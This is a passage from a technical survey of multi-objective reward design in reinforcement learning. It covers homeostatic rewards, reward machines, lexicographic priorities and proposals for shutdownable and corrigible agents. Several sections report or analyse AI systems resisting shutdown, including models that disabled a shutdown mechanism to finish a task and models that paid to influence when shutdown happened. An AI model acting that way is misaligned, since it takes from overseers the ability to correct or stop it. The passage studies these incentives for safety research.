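Suppose n is 2 and m is 1, so the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. With a food deficit of 5 and a water deficit of 1, the drive is 25 + 1 = 26. A unit of food lowers it to 16 + 1 = 17, which gives a reward of 9. A unit of water lowers it to 25, which gives a reward of 1. If the deficits are swapped, the reward is 9 for water and 1 for food. The relative reward for food and water therefore depends on the agent's needs.

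| Food deficit before eating | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | -1 |
| Surplus of 2 | -5 |

An agent with a fixed reward of 1 per unit of food has no reason to stop eating. If its reward instead depends on how close it is to a set point, it stops eating when it gets there, because more food would move it away again.

Squaring the deficits also makes the agent cautious. At a food deficit of 5, a guaranteed two units of food gives a reward of 25 − 9 = 16. A coin toss between nothing and four units gives either 0 or 24, which averages 12.

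With these settings, thirst doesn't affect the value of food, but it does if m is above 1. When n and m are both 2, the drive is the ordinary distance from the set points. At a food deficit of 5, a unit of food is then worth 0.98 if the water deficit is 1, but only 0.67 if the water deficit is 5. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that researchers have observed this kind of competition between needs in real behaviour.

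### Why this reward keeps deviations small

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the drive starts and ends. An agent that begins with deficits of 5 and 1 and removes both earns 26, whatever order it eats and drinks in. Discounting makes the order matter. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| Order | Rewards | Total | Discounted total | Discounted sum of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food first | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1 | 26 | 22.78 | 32.16 |
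| Water first | 1, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 26 | 20.97 | 50.26 |

In both rows, the discounted total is 26 minus a tenth of the last column. Keramati and Gutkin proved the general result, which is that maximising the discounted reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of drives. Yoshida and colleagues note a connection with reward shaping, which also gives a short proof. With x′ for the state after the step, the reward is

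d(x) − d(x′) = [d(x) − γd(x′)] − (1 − γ)d(x′)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping with potential −d, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The rest is a penalty proportional to the drive.

The discount factor has to be below 1, because at 1 the penalty disappears and every route to the set points earns the same total reward. The run also has to either end at the set points or go on forever with a bounded drive. If the agent can end its run early, it may have the same reason to do so as the robot that crashed to escape its step penalties. Once it has reached its set points, stopping earns 0, while getting hungry and eating again earns less than 0, because each loss comes before the gain that offsets it and is discounted less. A designer who wants the agent to survive therefore has to add a penalty for dying.

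Keeping the total deviation small can require temporarily moving away from a set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that heard a bell before each spell of cold. It learned to shiver at the bell, which raised its temperature before the cold came. If the cold will lower its temperature by 4 degrees, doing nothing gives a squared deviation of 16. Warming up by 2 degrees first gives 4 before the cold and 4 after it, for a total of 8.

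In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set points never needs to act again. Laurencon and colleagues let the internal state drift on its own, so the agent has to keep finding food. They show that the equivalence also holds in continuous time.

Because of this equivalence, rewarding changes in value doesn't correct a bad judgement about which states are better. In Booth and colleagues' study, one participant chose reward values for hunger and thirst that made it best to stay at the water and drink forever. In an unending version of the task, that policy would still be best if the agent were rewarded for changes in those values rather than the values themselves.

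### The weights inside the drive

The designer still has to decide how much one need counts against another. With squared deficits, a unit of food and a unit of water are equally valuable when the two deficits are equal, but their relative value depends on the units. If the designer measures water in units half as large, every water deficit doubles, and the same drink earns four times as much reward.

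This weighting matters even more when one agent's drive includes another agent's needs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy was either high or low. One agent, the possessor, had food and could eat it or pass it to its partner at each step. An agent with high energy had a 10% chance per step of dropping to low unless it was fed. The possessor's drive was 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. In some versions, the possessor's drive also included half of its partner's.

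Possessors that could observe their partner's energy rarely shared food when their drive left it out, because the reward gave them no reason to use that information. When the drive included the partner's hunger, the possessor learned to feed the partner, and both agents survived much longer. If the possessor could also observe the partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

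With a fixed weight of one half, a change in the partner's drive always counts half as much as an equal change in the possessor's own. Passing food to a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, but gives a well-fed possessor a 10% chance of an equal increase in its own drive. A possessor that looks one step ahead should share only if the weight on its partner's drive is above 0.1. Yoshida and Man compared versions of the drive only with one another, so their experiment doesn't show how a fixed reward for sharing would have performed.

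### Keeping a running total

An agent that has to reach a target, or avoid very bad runs, needs to know how much it has already earned. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds a quantity called stock to the state, which changes at each step:

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ

The designer chooses the starting stock, often the negative of a target. Without discounting, a robot with a target of ten deliveries starts at -10, and its stock shows how many deliveries it still needs.

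Dividing by γ restates the total in terms of the value of rewards at the current step. With γ = 0.9, delivering on every step forever gives a return of exactly 10. If a robot starts with a stock of -10 and makes a delivery, its new stock is -9/0.9 = -10, so it can still reach its target by delivering on every later step. If it stays idle first, its stock falls to -11.1, and no number of later deliveries can make up the difference.

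The current stock plus the future return always equals the starting stock plus the return of the whole run, apart from a scaling factor that depends only on the time. The agent can therefore aim for a result over the whole run without remembering how it earned its total. In the table, x is the starting stock plus the return of the whole run, and the agent maximises the average score.

| Goal | Score | Where the method is guaranteed to work |
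|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | x | Runs of limited length, or unending runs with discounting |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Minus the distance of x from 0 | The same |
| Best average over the worst runs, such as the worst 10% | x if it is negative, otherwise 0 | The same, with a suitable starting stock |
| Best chance of beating a target | 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | Runs of limited length |
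| Smallest average squared distance from a target | −x² | Runs of limited length |
| Best chance of beating a target by a set margin | 1 if x is above the margin, otherwise 0 | Runs of limited length without discounting |

The method plans one step at a time, tracking the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. For runs of limited length without discounting, it can maximise the average of any score. With discounting, it works only if multiplying returns by γ never changes which of two results is better. The goal in the last row breaks this condition. A lead of 5.5 exceeds a margin of 5, but multiplying it by 0.9 gives 4.95, which is below the margin.

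For unending runs, the guarantee also requires a limit on how much a small change in x can alter the score. The chance of beating a target doesn't meet this requirement, because the score jumps from 0 to 1 as the total passes the target. Suppose the target is 0, and at each step the agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Collecting the reward at any step beats the target, so waiting one more step never lowers the agent's chance of success, and an agent that plans step by step may wait forever.

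Homeostatic reward is closely related to the stock method. Suppose the stock has one entry for each need, starting at -5 for food and -1 for water, and each unit of food or water adds 1 to its entry. The score is minus the sum of the squared entries. Without discounting, the first unit of food improves the score by 9 and the first unit of water by 1, matching the rewards in the earlier example. With discounting, the methods differ because the stock method scores only the final total, while drive reduction also penalises deviations along the way.

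The paper also tests a neural network version on the Atari game Pong. A single trained agent could achieve a range of scores, and the researchers chose which one by setting the starting stock. An agent that earns a reward of 1 for every point would always try for the highest score.

### Switching the reward between stages

A reward machine is a finite automaton, meaning it has a fixed list of stages and a rule for moving between them. It tracks which stage a task has reached, so the same event can bring a different reward in each stage.

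Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch a parcel from a depot and then take it to a customer's door, but observes only its own location.

| Stage | Event | Reward | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Reaches the depot | 0 | Carrying |
| Fetching | Reaches the door | 0 | Fetching |
| Carrying | Reaches the door | 1 | Fetching |
| Fetching | Collision | -50 | Fetching |
| Carrying | Collision | -60 | Fetching |

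If the reward depended only on location, the robot would earn as much for reaching the door empty-handed as with a parcel, so it could skip the depot and keep returning to the door. With the reward machine, it earns nothing at the door unless it has picked up a parcel since its last delivery. The penalty for a collision is also larger when the robot is carrying a parcel, because the parcel is lost. It equals the reward for 60 deliveries instead of 50.

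The robot has to observe the stage as well as its location, because the stage determines whether it should head for the depot or the door. With 100 locations and two stages, there are 200 states, and the reward is Markov over them.

Reward machines also make it safer to reward progress. In Marklund and colleagues' example, a flat reward for reaching a means to an end led the agent to stay there forever. If the delivery robot earns 0.2 for reaching the depot while it is fetching, it gains nothing by waiting there, because it has already moved to the carrying stage. It can earn the bonus again only after a delivery or a collision. The designer still has to check the bonus's size, since anything above 60 would make it worthwhile for the robot to crash and fetch another parcel.

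### Removing the reward for longer runs

An agent can usually get more reward if its run lasts longer, which gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. To remove this reason, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. DReST gives less reward for run lengths that the agent has already chosen often.

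The agent plays a series of runs in the same small grid, where it collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin worth c in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

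In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a four-step run and 3 in an eight-step run. Dividing by m makes each of these coins worth about 1, so the eight-step run no longer gives more reward. The power of λ then lowers the reward when the agent chooses the same length too often. With λ = 0.9 and 64 runs in a series, as in the experiment, an agent that always takes the best available coin earns the following totals.

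| How the agent chooses the length | Total over 64 runs |
|---|---|
| Always long | 18.8 |
| Coin toss before each run | 66.9 on average |
| Long 32 times, then short 32 times | 101.6 |

The last plan earns the most, but the agent can't follow it, because every run looks the same to the agent and it doesn't remember earlier ones. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent is to choose each run length with equal probability and collect as much as possible in runs of that length.

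They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with a fixed reward equal to the value of each coin. "Neutrality" measures how random the agent's choice between the two lengths is. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each equally often. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
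|---|---|---|
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Fixed | 0.199 | 0.936 |

In a real task, the designer may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out in a grid where one coin was worth more than the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much, which means the agent still chose each length at least 11% of the time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with DReST and tested them on 200 grids not used in training. Networks trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and were 11% and 18% more useful than those trained with a fixed reward. The researchers suggest that random choices may have reduced overfitting to the training grids. They also trained a language model to choose between written descriptions of actions in a grid, and it reached maximum usefulness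 and a neutrality of 0.96.

A deployed agent shouldn't decide at random whether to let people switch it off. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent willing to choose its run length at random wouldn't do this, because it has no reason to give anything up to change the odds of each length. Under some further assumptions, the agent ranks its options by adding up each option's values across the possible run lengths, without weighting them by how likely each length is.

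For example, suppose a run is equally likely to end early, with a value of 2, or late, with a value of 3. The agent can raise the chance of a late ending to 99% by giving up 0.2 of value in either case. An ordinary agent would do this, because its average value rises from 2.5 to 2.79. A neutral agent goes by the sum of the two values, which falls from 5 to 4.6, so it wouldn't.

The language models tested so far don't fully behave this way. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post about the later experiments, reports a test in which models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, which a neutral agent should never do. DReST training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

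Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a longer run is often worth having. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent needs the longer run to collect both coins. If it can collect one coin in the short run, a DReST agent averages 1.5 coins and an ordinary agent gets 2. The DReST agent still has a perfect usefulness score, because each run is scored only against other runs of the same length. If the long run offered 100 coins, the DReST agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary agent would get 100.

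The same problem could affect ordinary maintenance. Suppose a flat battery ends the delivery robot's run, and recharging takes as long as three deliveries. A neutral robot would count the lost deliveries but not the benefit of a longer run, so it might never recharge.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent that reliably prefers longer runs may resist shutdown. Both sides therefore accept that neutrality has a drawback but disagree over whether it is worth accepting. Thorstad argues that expecting agents to resist shutdown when the result would be catastrophic requires many more assumptions and much more evidence.

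### One number on a larger state

Each of these rewards is still a single number, and it becomes Markov once the state includes the internal variables or history it depends on, as with the multipliers in the previous section. The reward then implies an exchange rate between objectives in each of these larger states. Changing the agent's internal state or history changes that rate, but the agent still has to trade one objective against another.

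| Reward | What the designer adds to the state | What the designer still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic | The current deficits | Set points, units and the shape of the drive |
| Stock | The total so far | The score for each total and the starting stock |
| Reward machine | The stage of the task | A reward for each event in each stage |
| DReST | How often the agent has chosen each run length | λ and an estimate of m |

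A designer can still calculate indifference points, but must do so for a range of internal states. Suppose the delivery robot has a quota of ten parcels a day. Its reward for each delivery is the reduction in the squared shortfall, and its reward for a collision is −200.

| Parcel | Reward | Highest collision risk at which the trip is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19 | 8.7% |
| Fifth | 11 | 5.2% |
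| Eighth | 5 | 2.4% |
| Tenth | 1 | 0.5% |
| Eleventh | -1 | None |

At a collision risk of 2% per trip, the robot makes eight deliveries and stops. A fixed reward would make it either drive all day or never leave its base. Under the original fixed reward, 50 deliveries could also make up for a guaranteed collision. The quota prevents this by limiting the total reward for a day's deliveries to 100.

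The robot still accepts a risk of up to 8.7% on its first trip, far more than the original reward allowed. To limit that risk to one in 5,001, the firm would have to raise the penalty to 95,000. If the quota resets each day, three days of deliveries also earn 300, which is more than the penalty for one collision. Someone who thinks no delivery is worth any risk of a death would still reject this reward, however large the penalty.

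DReST is a partial exception because the agent can't see the added part of the state, which records how often it has chosen each length. If an agent sees the full state, no fixed reward can make random choice its only optimal policy, as with rock, paper, scissors. With the record hidden, a coin toss is strictly better than always choosing the same length.

Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths can't be maximising expected utility over single runs, because its preferences are incomplete. Over the whole series of 64 runs, however, it maximises an ordinary sum of rewards. If the coins in a long run are worth more even after dividing by an estimate of m, the agent has to trade their extra value against varying its choices. The designer sets this trade-off through λ, and a lower λ makes the agent give up more coins for variety.

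## Strict priorities, thresholds and vector rewards

The rewards in the previous section all reach the agent as a single number. A designer can instead give the agent a separate reward for each objective and a rule for choosing between the totals. The rule may put one objective strictly first, set a threshold for it, or apply a utility function to all the totals.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives. The agent prefers the policy that does better on the highest-ranked objective, and considers the next objective only if the policies tie exactly. Dictionaries order words the same way, so "azure" comes before "bad" whatever the later letters are.

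Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 which preferences produce such an order. He kept three of the utility axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) and dropped continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states his theorem, a person's preferences satisfy those three axioms if and only if some function gives each outcome a list of numbers such that the person always prefers the lottery whose list of averages ranks higher lexicographically. Ordinary utility is the case where the list has one entry.

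One can change the lists in more ways than ordinary utilities without changing any decision. One can rescale each entry, shift its zero point, and also add any multiple of a higher-ranked entry to a lower-ranked one. Suppose the delivery robot's first entry is minus its number of collisions and its second is its number of deliveries. Subtracting 50 from the second entry for every collision changes no decision, because the second entry matters only when the collision risks are equal, so the exchange rate between the two objectives has no meaning.

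Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman add an axiom called Safety First, under which two entries are enough. It assumes one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. A lottery with probability q of disaster and an average utility of v over its safe outcomes then has the list

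(−q, (1 − q)v)

so the person compares the risks of disaster first and looks at v only if those are equal.

For runs with many steps, the model assumes that past events don't affect preferences about the future. If a step earns r and the rest of the run has the list (−q, w), where q is the probability of disaster, the whole run has the list (−q, (1 − q)r + γw). A delivery that earns 1 therefore adds only 0.9 to the second entry if a 10% risk of disaster follows it. A run that ends in disaster is equally bad however many deliveries came before the disaster.

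Strict priority has a practical advantage over a limit on average risk. Under such a limit, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under strict priority, a finite environment always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting point.

Their proof requires a discount factor below 1 for every objective, but the formula above doesn't discount the risk of disaster. Discounting it could make the robot prefer a higher risk later to a lower risk now. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 2% risk 100 steps from now counts as about 0.73%, so the robot would choose it over a 1% risk now.

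### The cost, and what a threshold changes

Suppose the delivery firm has two plans for the next day.

| Plan | Collision risk | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.0100% | 0 |
| Busy | 0.0101% | 1,000 |

If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the firm must choose the quiet plan. The risks differ by one in a million, so a firm that made this choice every day would give up a billion deliveries for each collision it avoided. It would make the same choice if the busy plan offered a million deliveries a day. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

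Adding a threshold reverses the result. If the firm treats any risk up to 0.02% as good enough, the two plans tie on safety and the busy plan wins on deliveries. But the firm again has to choose a number. Below the threshold, reducing risk counts for nothing, so a plan with a 0.0199% risk and 1,001 deliveries beats one with no risk and 1,000 deliveries. Above the threshold, any reduction in risk still outweighs any number of deliveries, so a plan with a 0.0200% risk and no deliveries beats one with a 0.0201% risk and 1,000 deliveries.

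Another option is to count small differences as ties, wherever they occur. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses such a tolerance. Tolerances like this can make preferences cyclic. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 percentage points and the firm has three plans.

| Plan | Collision risk | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0100% | 0 |
| B | 0.0108% | 500 |
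| C | 0.0116% | 1,000 |

B beats A and C beats B, because each pair ties on safety. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 0.0016 points, which is more than the tolerance. The firm can break this cycle by comparing every plan with the safest one available. Only A and B are then within the tolerance, and the firm chooses B. But if A becomes unavailable, B is the safest plan and C is within the tolerance, so the firm switches to C, even though it would not have chosen A.

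### Learning with ranked objectives

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for strict priorities. The simpler kind works as follows.

1. For each objective, the agent keeps a separate estimate of the return from every action in every state.
2. In its current state, it finds the best estimate for the first objective and discards every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
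3. It filters the remaining actions in the same way on the second objective, then the third, and so on.
4. It picks at random from the actions that are left. Occasionally it tries any action at random, so that it keeps learning.
5. After each step it updates all its estimates. For each objective, it assumes that its future actions will pass the filters of the higher-ranked objectives.

The tolerance is necessary because estimates learned from experience almost never tie exactly. Without it, tiny errors in the estimates for the first objective would determine nearly every choice.

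Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite environment with bounded rewards if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and learns at suitable rates. The tolerance must also be smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions. This presumably means the smallest gap above zero, because the literal condition excludes exact ties, and without ties the second objective would never matter. Designers generally can't know this gap in advance.

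For any tolerance τ, there is a weaker guarantee that the return on the first objective will, in the long run, be at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best possible. Suppose each collision earns -1 on the first objective and γ is 0.99. A tolerance of 0.0001 then allows up to 0.01 extra collisions per run, after discounting. To keep the excess below one in a million, which is the gap between the quiet and busy plans, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.00000001.

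The second kind of algorithm adjusts a policy directly. It improves the policy on the first objective and, more slowly, on the second, with the constraint that performance on the first must not drop by more than a shrinking tolerance. Multipliers enforce this constraint, as in the constrained problems described earlier. The ranked version has the same convergence guarantees as the ordinary algorithm it builds on, so if that algorithm finds only a local optimum, the ranked version does too.

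Skalse and colleagues compared both kinds with three algorithms for constrained problems. Each task had a reward and a cost, and the ranked agents minimised the cost first.

| Task | Cost | Result for the ranked agents |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | All were quite safe, and the filtering agent earned the most reward of the safe agents |
| Cross a grid to a goal, with random pushes | Entering unsafe squares | The filtering agent was the safest but earned no reward, and the other two ranked agents earned the most |
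| Drive through a busy intersection | Collisions | All collided about as often as a random agent, but still learned to collect more reward |

Skalse and colleagues describe the last result as failing gracefully, because the agents made progress on the second objective when the first was too hard. A designer who gave avoiding collisions top priority might disagree, because an agent that can't learn which actions cause collisions may rate all its actions as equally risky and then choose among them by the lower-priority objective. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning.

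One advantage of a strict ranking over a constraint is that the designer doesn't need to know how safe a policy can be. If every policy carries some risk, no policy can meet a limit of zero, but an agent that ranks safety first still looks for the policy with the lowest risk.

Thresholds make learning harder because standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the next reward and the value of what follows. With a threshold, the value of what follows also depends on the past. A robot that may scrape at most five kerbs a day should drive differently after four scrapes than after none, even from the same spot. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. They propose fixes that improve performance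 in many cases, and a new algorithm that they say could solve both problems.

### Two ways of valuing separate totals

With vector rewards, a utility function u can turn the totals into a score in the two ways compared earlier for the fast, careful and steady policies. With G for the list of totals from one run, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define them as

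value of the average outcome = u(average of G)

average value of each run = average of u(G)

They call these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. The two are equal if u is a weighted sum.

One of their examples is a mining company that must deliver a fixed amount of ore under contract. It can run its usual operations or move most of its workers to a risky exploratory dig. Its utility is the value of the ore, minus a penalty and an estimated cost h to its reputation if it breaks the contract. They give no figures, so suppose ore sells for $1,000 a tonne, the contract is for 100 tonnes, and the penalty is $40,000. Usual operations always produce 105 tonnes, while the dig produces 300 tonnes or nothing with equal probability.

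| Plan | Average output | Value of the average outcome | Average value of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual operations | 105 tonnes | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Exploratory dig | 150 tonnes | $150,000 | $130,000 − h/2 |

Scoring the average outcome favors the dig, however large h is, because the dig's average output of 150 tonnes satisfies the contract. But in half of all runs the company delivers nothing and pays the penalty, so scoring each run separately favors usual operations whenever h is above $50,000. Scoring each run separately is right here because the customer needs the ore every time. Scoring the average outcome would suit a goal that concerns an average, such as a factory's mean emissions over many production runs.

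The company may not know how much a broken contract would damage its reputation. Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the best policy for each of many values of h and letting the managers choose among the policies after they see what each one does. The managers then only have to judge whether h is above or below $50,000. A single neural network can learn all these policies if it takes h as an input, and experience gathered under one value of h helps it learn the policies for other values.

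A nonlinear utility complicates learning. The agent generally needs a record of its past rewards, as it does with thresholds, and reward shaping can go wrong. Potential-based shaping changes every run's total by the same amount, which is harmless when the agent maximises the total itself. But if the starting state has a potential of 10, the usual output of 105 counts as 95, and the run is scored as if the contract had been broken. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest treating the shaping reward as a separate objective.

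### Soft maximin and loss aversion

A utility function can protect the lowest-scoring objective without ranking the objectives. Maximin, the strictest version, scores a policy only by its lowest objective value. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested softer versions in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. These transform each objective so that losses weigh more than gains, then add up the results.

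Their most successful function, SFELLA, is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The table compares it with the alternatives. For SEBA, the loss is in a safety objective and the gain is in task performance.

| Function | Formula | Score for a loss of 2 | Gain that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | x | -2 | 2 |
| SFELLA | As above | -6.39 | 594 |
| ELA | 1 − e^(−x) | -6.39 | None is large enough |
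| LELA | 1 + x − e^(−x) | -8.39 | 7.39 |
| SEBA | −x² for safety, x for performance | -4 | 4 |

With SFELLA, the gain needed to offset a loss rises very steeply with the size of the loss. A loss of 1 needs a gain of about 4.6, but a loss of 3 needs a gain of about 194 million. The choice of units therefore matters a great deal, because a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 3 when measured in units a third as large.

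Smith and colleagues used four small grid worlds, each with a performance objective and a safety objective. In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor to a destination and may drop one if it carries two. In UnbreakableBottles, it can pick up a bottle it has dropped. In Sokoban, it has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. In Doors, it can take a long route or a shortcut through doors that it should close behind it.

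They compared the functions with a thresholded method that first raises safety to a set level and then maximises performance. The scores are averages over 5,000 rounds of learning, repeated 100 times.

| Environment | SFELLA | SEBA | Plain sum | Thresholded method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 28.71 | 28.76 | 27.09 |
| Doors | 4.38 | -0.48 | -0.47 | 3.87 |
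| Sokoban | -10.29 | -14.98 | -14.97 | 10.76 |

SFELLA did much better than the thresholded method in BreakableBottles and much worse in Sokoban. The best of the new functions performed about as well as the thresholded method after training, so the gains came mainly from making fewer mistakes while learning. The plain sum scored highest in UnbreakableBottles, where the agent can undo its mistakes.

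The results also depended on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the safety rewards in Sokoban by 10 raised SFELLA's score to 10.92, level with the thresholded method. In BreakableBottles, multiplying them by 100 lowered SFELLA's score from 6.54 to -3.49, while the plain sum scored 6.05. Changes to the performance rewards harmed SFELLA's scores less.

Differences in safety above the threshold have no effect in the thresholded method, whereas SFELLA's score reflects differences across the whole range. This might explain why SFELLA learns faster. To test this, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before applying SFELLA, so that its score changed in steps. Coarse steps removed its advantage in BreakableBottles.

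In these tests, the agent applied the functions to its estimates of future return. When the researchers applied them to each step's reward instead, SFELLA lost its lead in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded method in Doors. They attribute the difference to learning speed and expect both versions to reach the same values eventually. But the two versions won't always reach the same values, because they maximize different quantities. For example, three separate losses of 1 score about -5.2 in total, while a combined loss of 3 scores about -19.1.

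The final measure also uses a fixed exchange rate, counting one unit of safety as 10 to 50 units of performance, depending on the environment. A different rate could have changed which method ranked first.

### Ranking safety above the task

Some researchers want strict priorities for the most important safety requirements. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply them to a robot with a shutdown button. The robot should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise do its task well. If it adds a value for shutting down to the value of its task, a valuable enough task outweighs the instruction to shut down. A fixed preference about shutdown also fails, because a robot that always prefers to stay on will try to keep people from pressing the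 button, and one that always prefers to be off will try to get someone to press it.

Benavoli and colleagues make the preference depend on the instruction, so that shutting down is better if the person asks for it and staying on is better otherwise. They rank this preference strictly above the task. They suggest the same priority for a language model's system prompt, the instructions an operator gives it before a user's messages. Current models don't reliably behave this way. In experiments they cite, models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than in the user's message.

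An infinite gap is necessary only if the task's value has no upper limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) caps that value at B, so finite weights are enough. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions, or heads. The weights in the table are one set that meets the paper's conditions.

| Head | Score | Example weight |
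|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting for a person's approval, -1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the estimated chance that the off switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent tells people is true, otherwise -1 | 22 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works | 21 |
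| Task | Usefulness, between -B and B | 1 |

With weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order, the conditions are

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

where |c| is the smallest impact penalty that must always outweigh the task. The example uses B = 1 and |c| = 0.1. Acting without approval then costs 68 points, while the most an agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task together is 67. Nayebi proves that, in a game with one decision and exact scores, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Among policies that do all this, it chooses the most useful.

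This combination is a weighted sum, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic, so some trades remain possible. Suppose the agent had an extra action that lowered the switch's chance of working by 5 percentage points and carried no other penalty. The agent would lose 23 × 0.05 = 1.15 points by taking it, and a task gain of up to 2 points could make up for that. A strict ranking would rule out this trade however large the task gain.

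Nayebi also proves that no single scalar reward can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in a certain class of environments. A weighted sum of five heads is still one number per step, so the result seems to apply to it too. The proof relies on an action that lets the agent replace its rewards with larger ones. The one-decision game avoids the problem because it leaves out that action. Separate heads are still useful in practice because a designer can test each one and see its weight.

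The order of the heads also matters. In the example, the penalty is 44 points for a lie and at most 21 for impact, so the agent would accept any amount of damage to avoid telling a lie. It may be hard to find an order that is right in every case. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* used two different rankings in its experiments because only two of its four objectives had a natural order.

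Another objection is that noise in measurements of the top objective can override every objective below it. For the difference in risk between the quiet and busy plans to be twice its standard error, each plan would need about 800 million days of testing. After 10,000 days, each plan would average about one collision, so luck would usually determine which one looked safer. Under a strict ranking, that luck would also determine whether the firm made any deliveries. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) studies a simple version of this learning problem, in which the agent observes every objective with random noise.

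Nayebi's weights have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the agent can ask for approval of either a useful action or a useless one. Both requests should score 1 for deference, but a learned head might score the useful one 0.94 and the useless one 1. This error lowers the useful request's total by 34 × 0.06 = 2.04 points, which is more than the range of the task score, so the agent asks to do the useless thing. With larger safety weights, smaller errors can change the agent's choice, and under a strict ranking any such error is enough. If the agent ignored differences in safety scores below some tolerance, the task score could affect its choice again, but the agent would also ignore real safety differences of that size.

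Nayebi proves that small errors in the heads lead to only a small probability of unsafe behaviour. This doesn't answer the objection, because an agent can be safe and still nearly useless. The accompanying guarantee is only that the benefit to people isn't negative.

The guarantee for runs with many decisions is also very restrictive, because it requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅. The margin for low impact is |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, it is less than M/4. The condition therefore requires 2γ/(1 − γ) to be below 1/4, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent almost ignores everything beyond its next decision. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as the discount factor approaches 1, but wider gaps also increase M, so the discount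 factor must still be below 1/9.

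## Combining several rewards when training language models

Developers of language models usually want an answer to be correct, helpful, harmless, in the right format and not too long. They typically score each quality separately and train the model on a weighted sum of the scores. How much of one quality makes up for a loss in another then depends on the weights, the scale of each score, and what the training algorithm does to the sum.

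### How an answer gets its score

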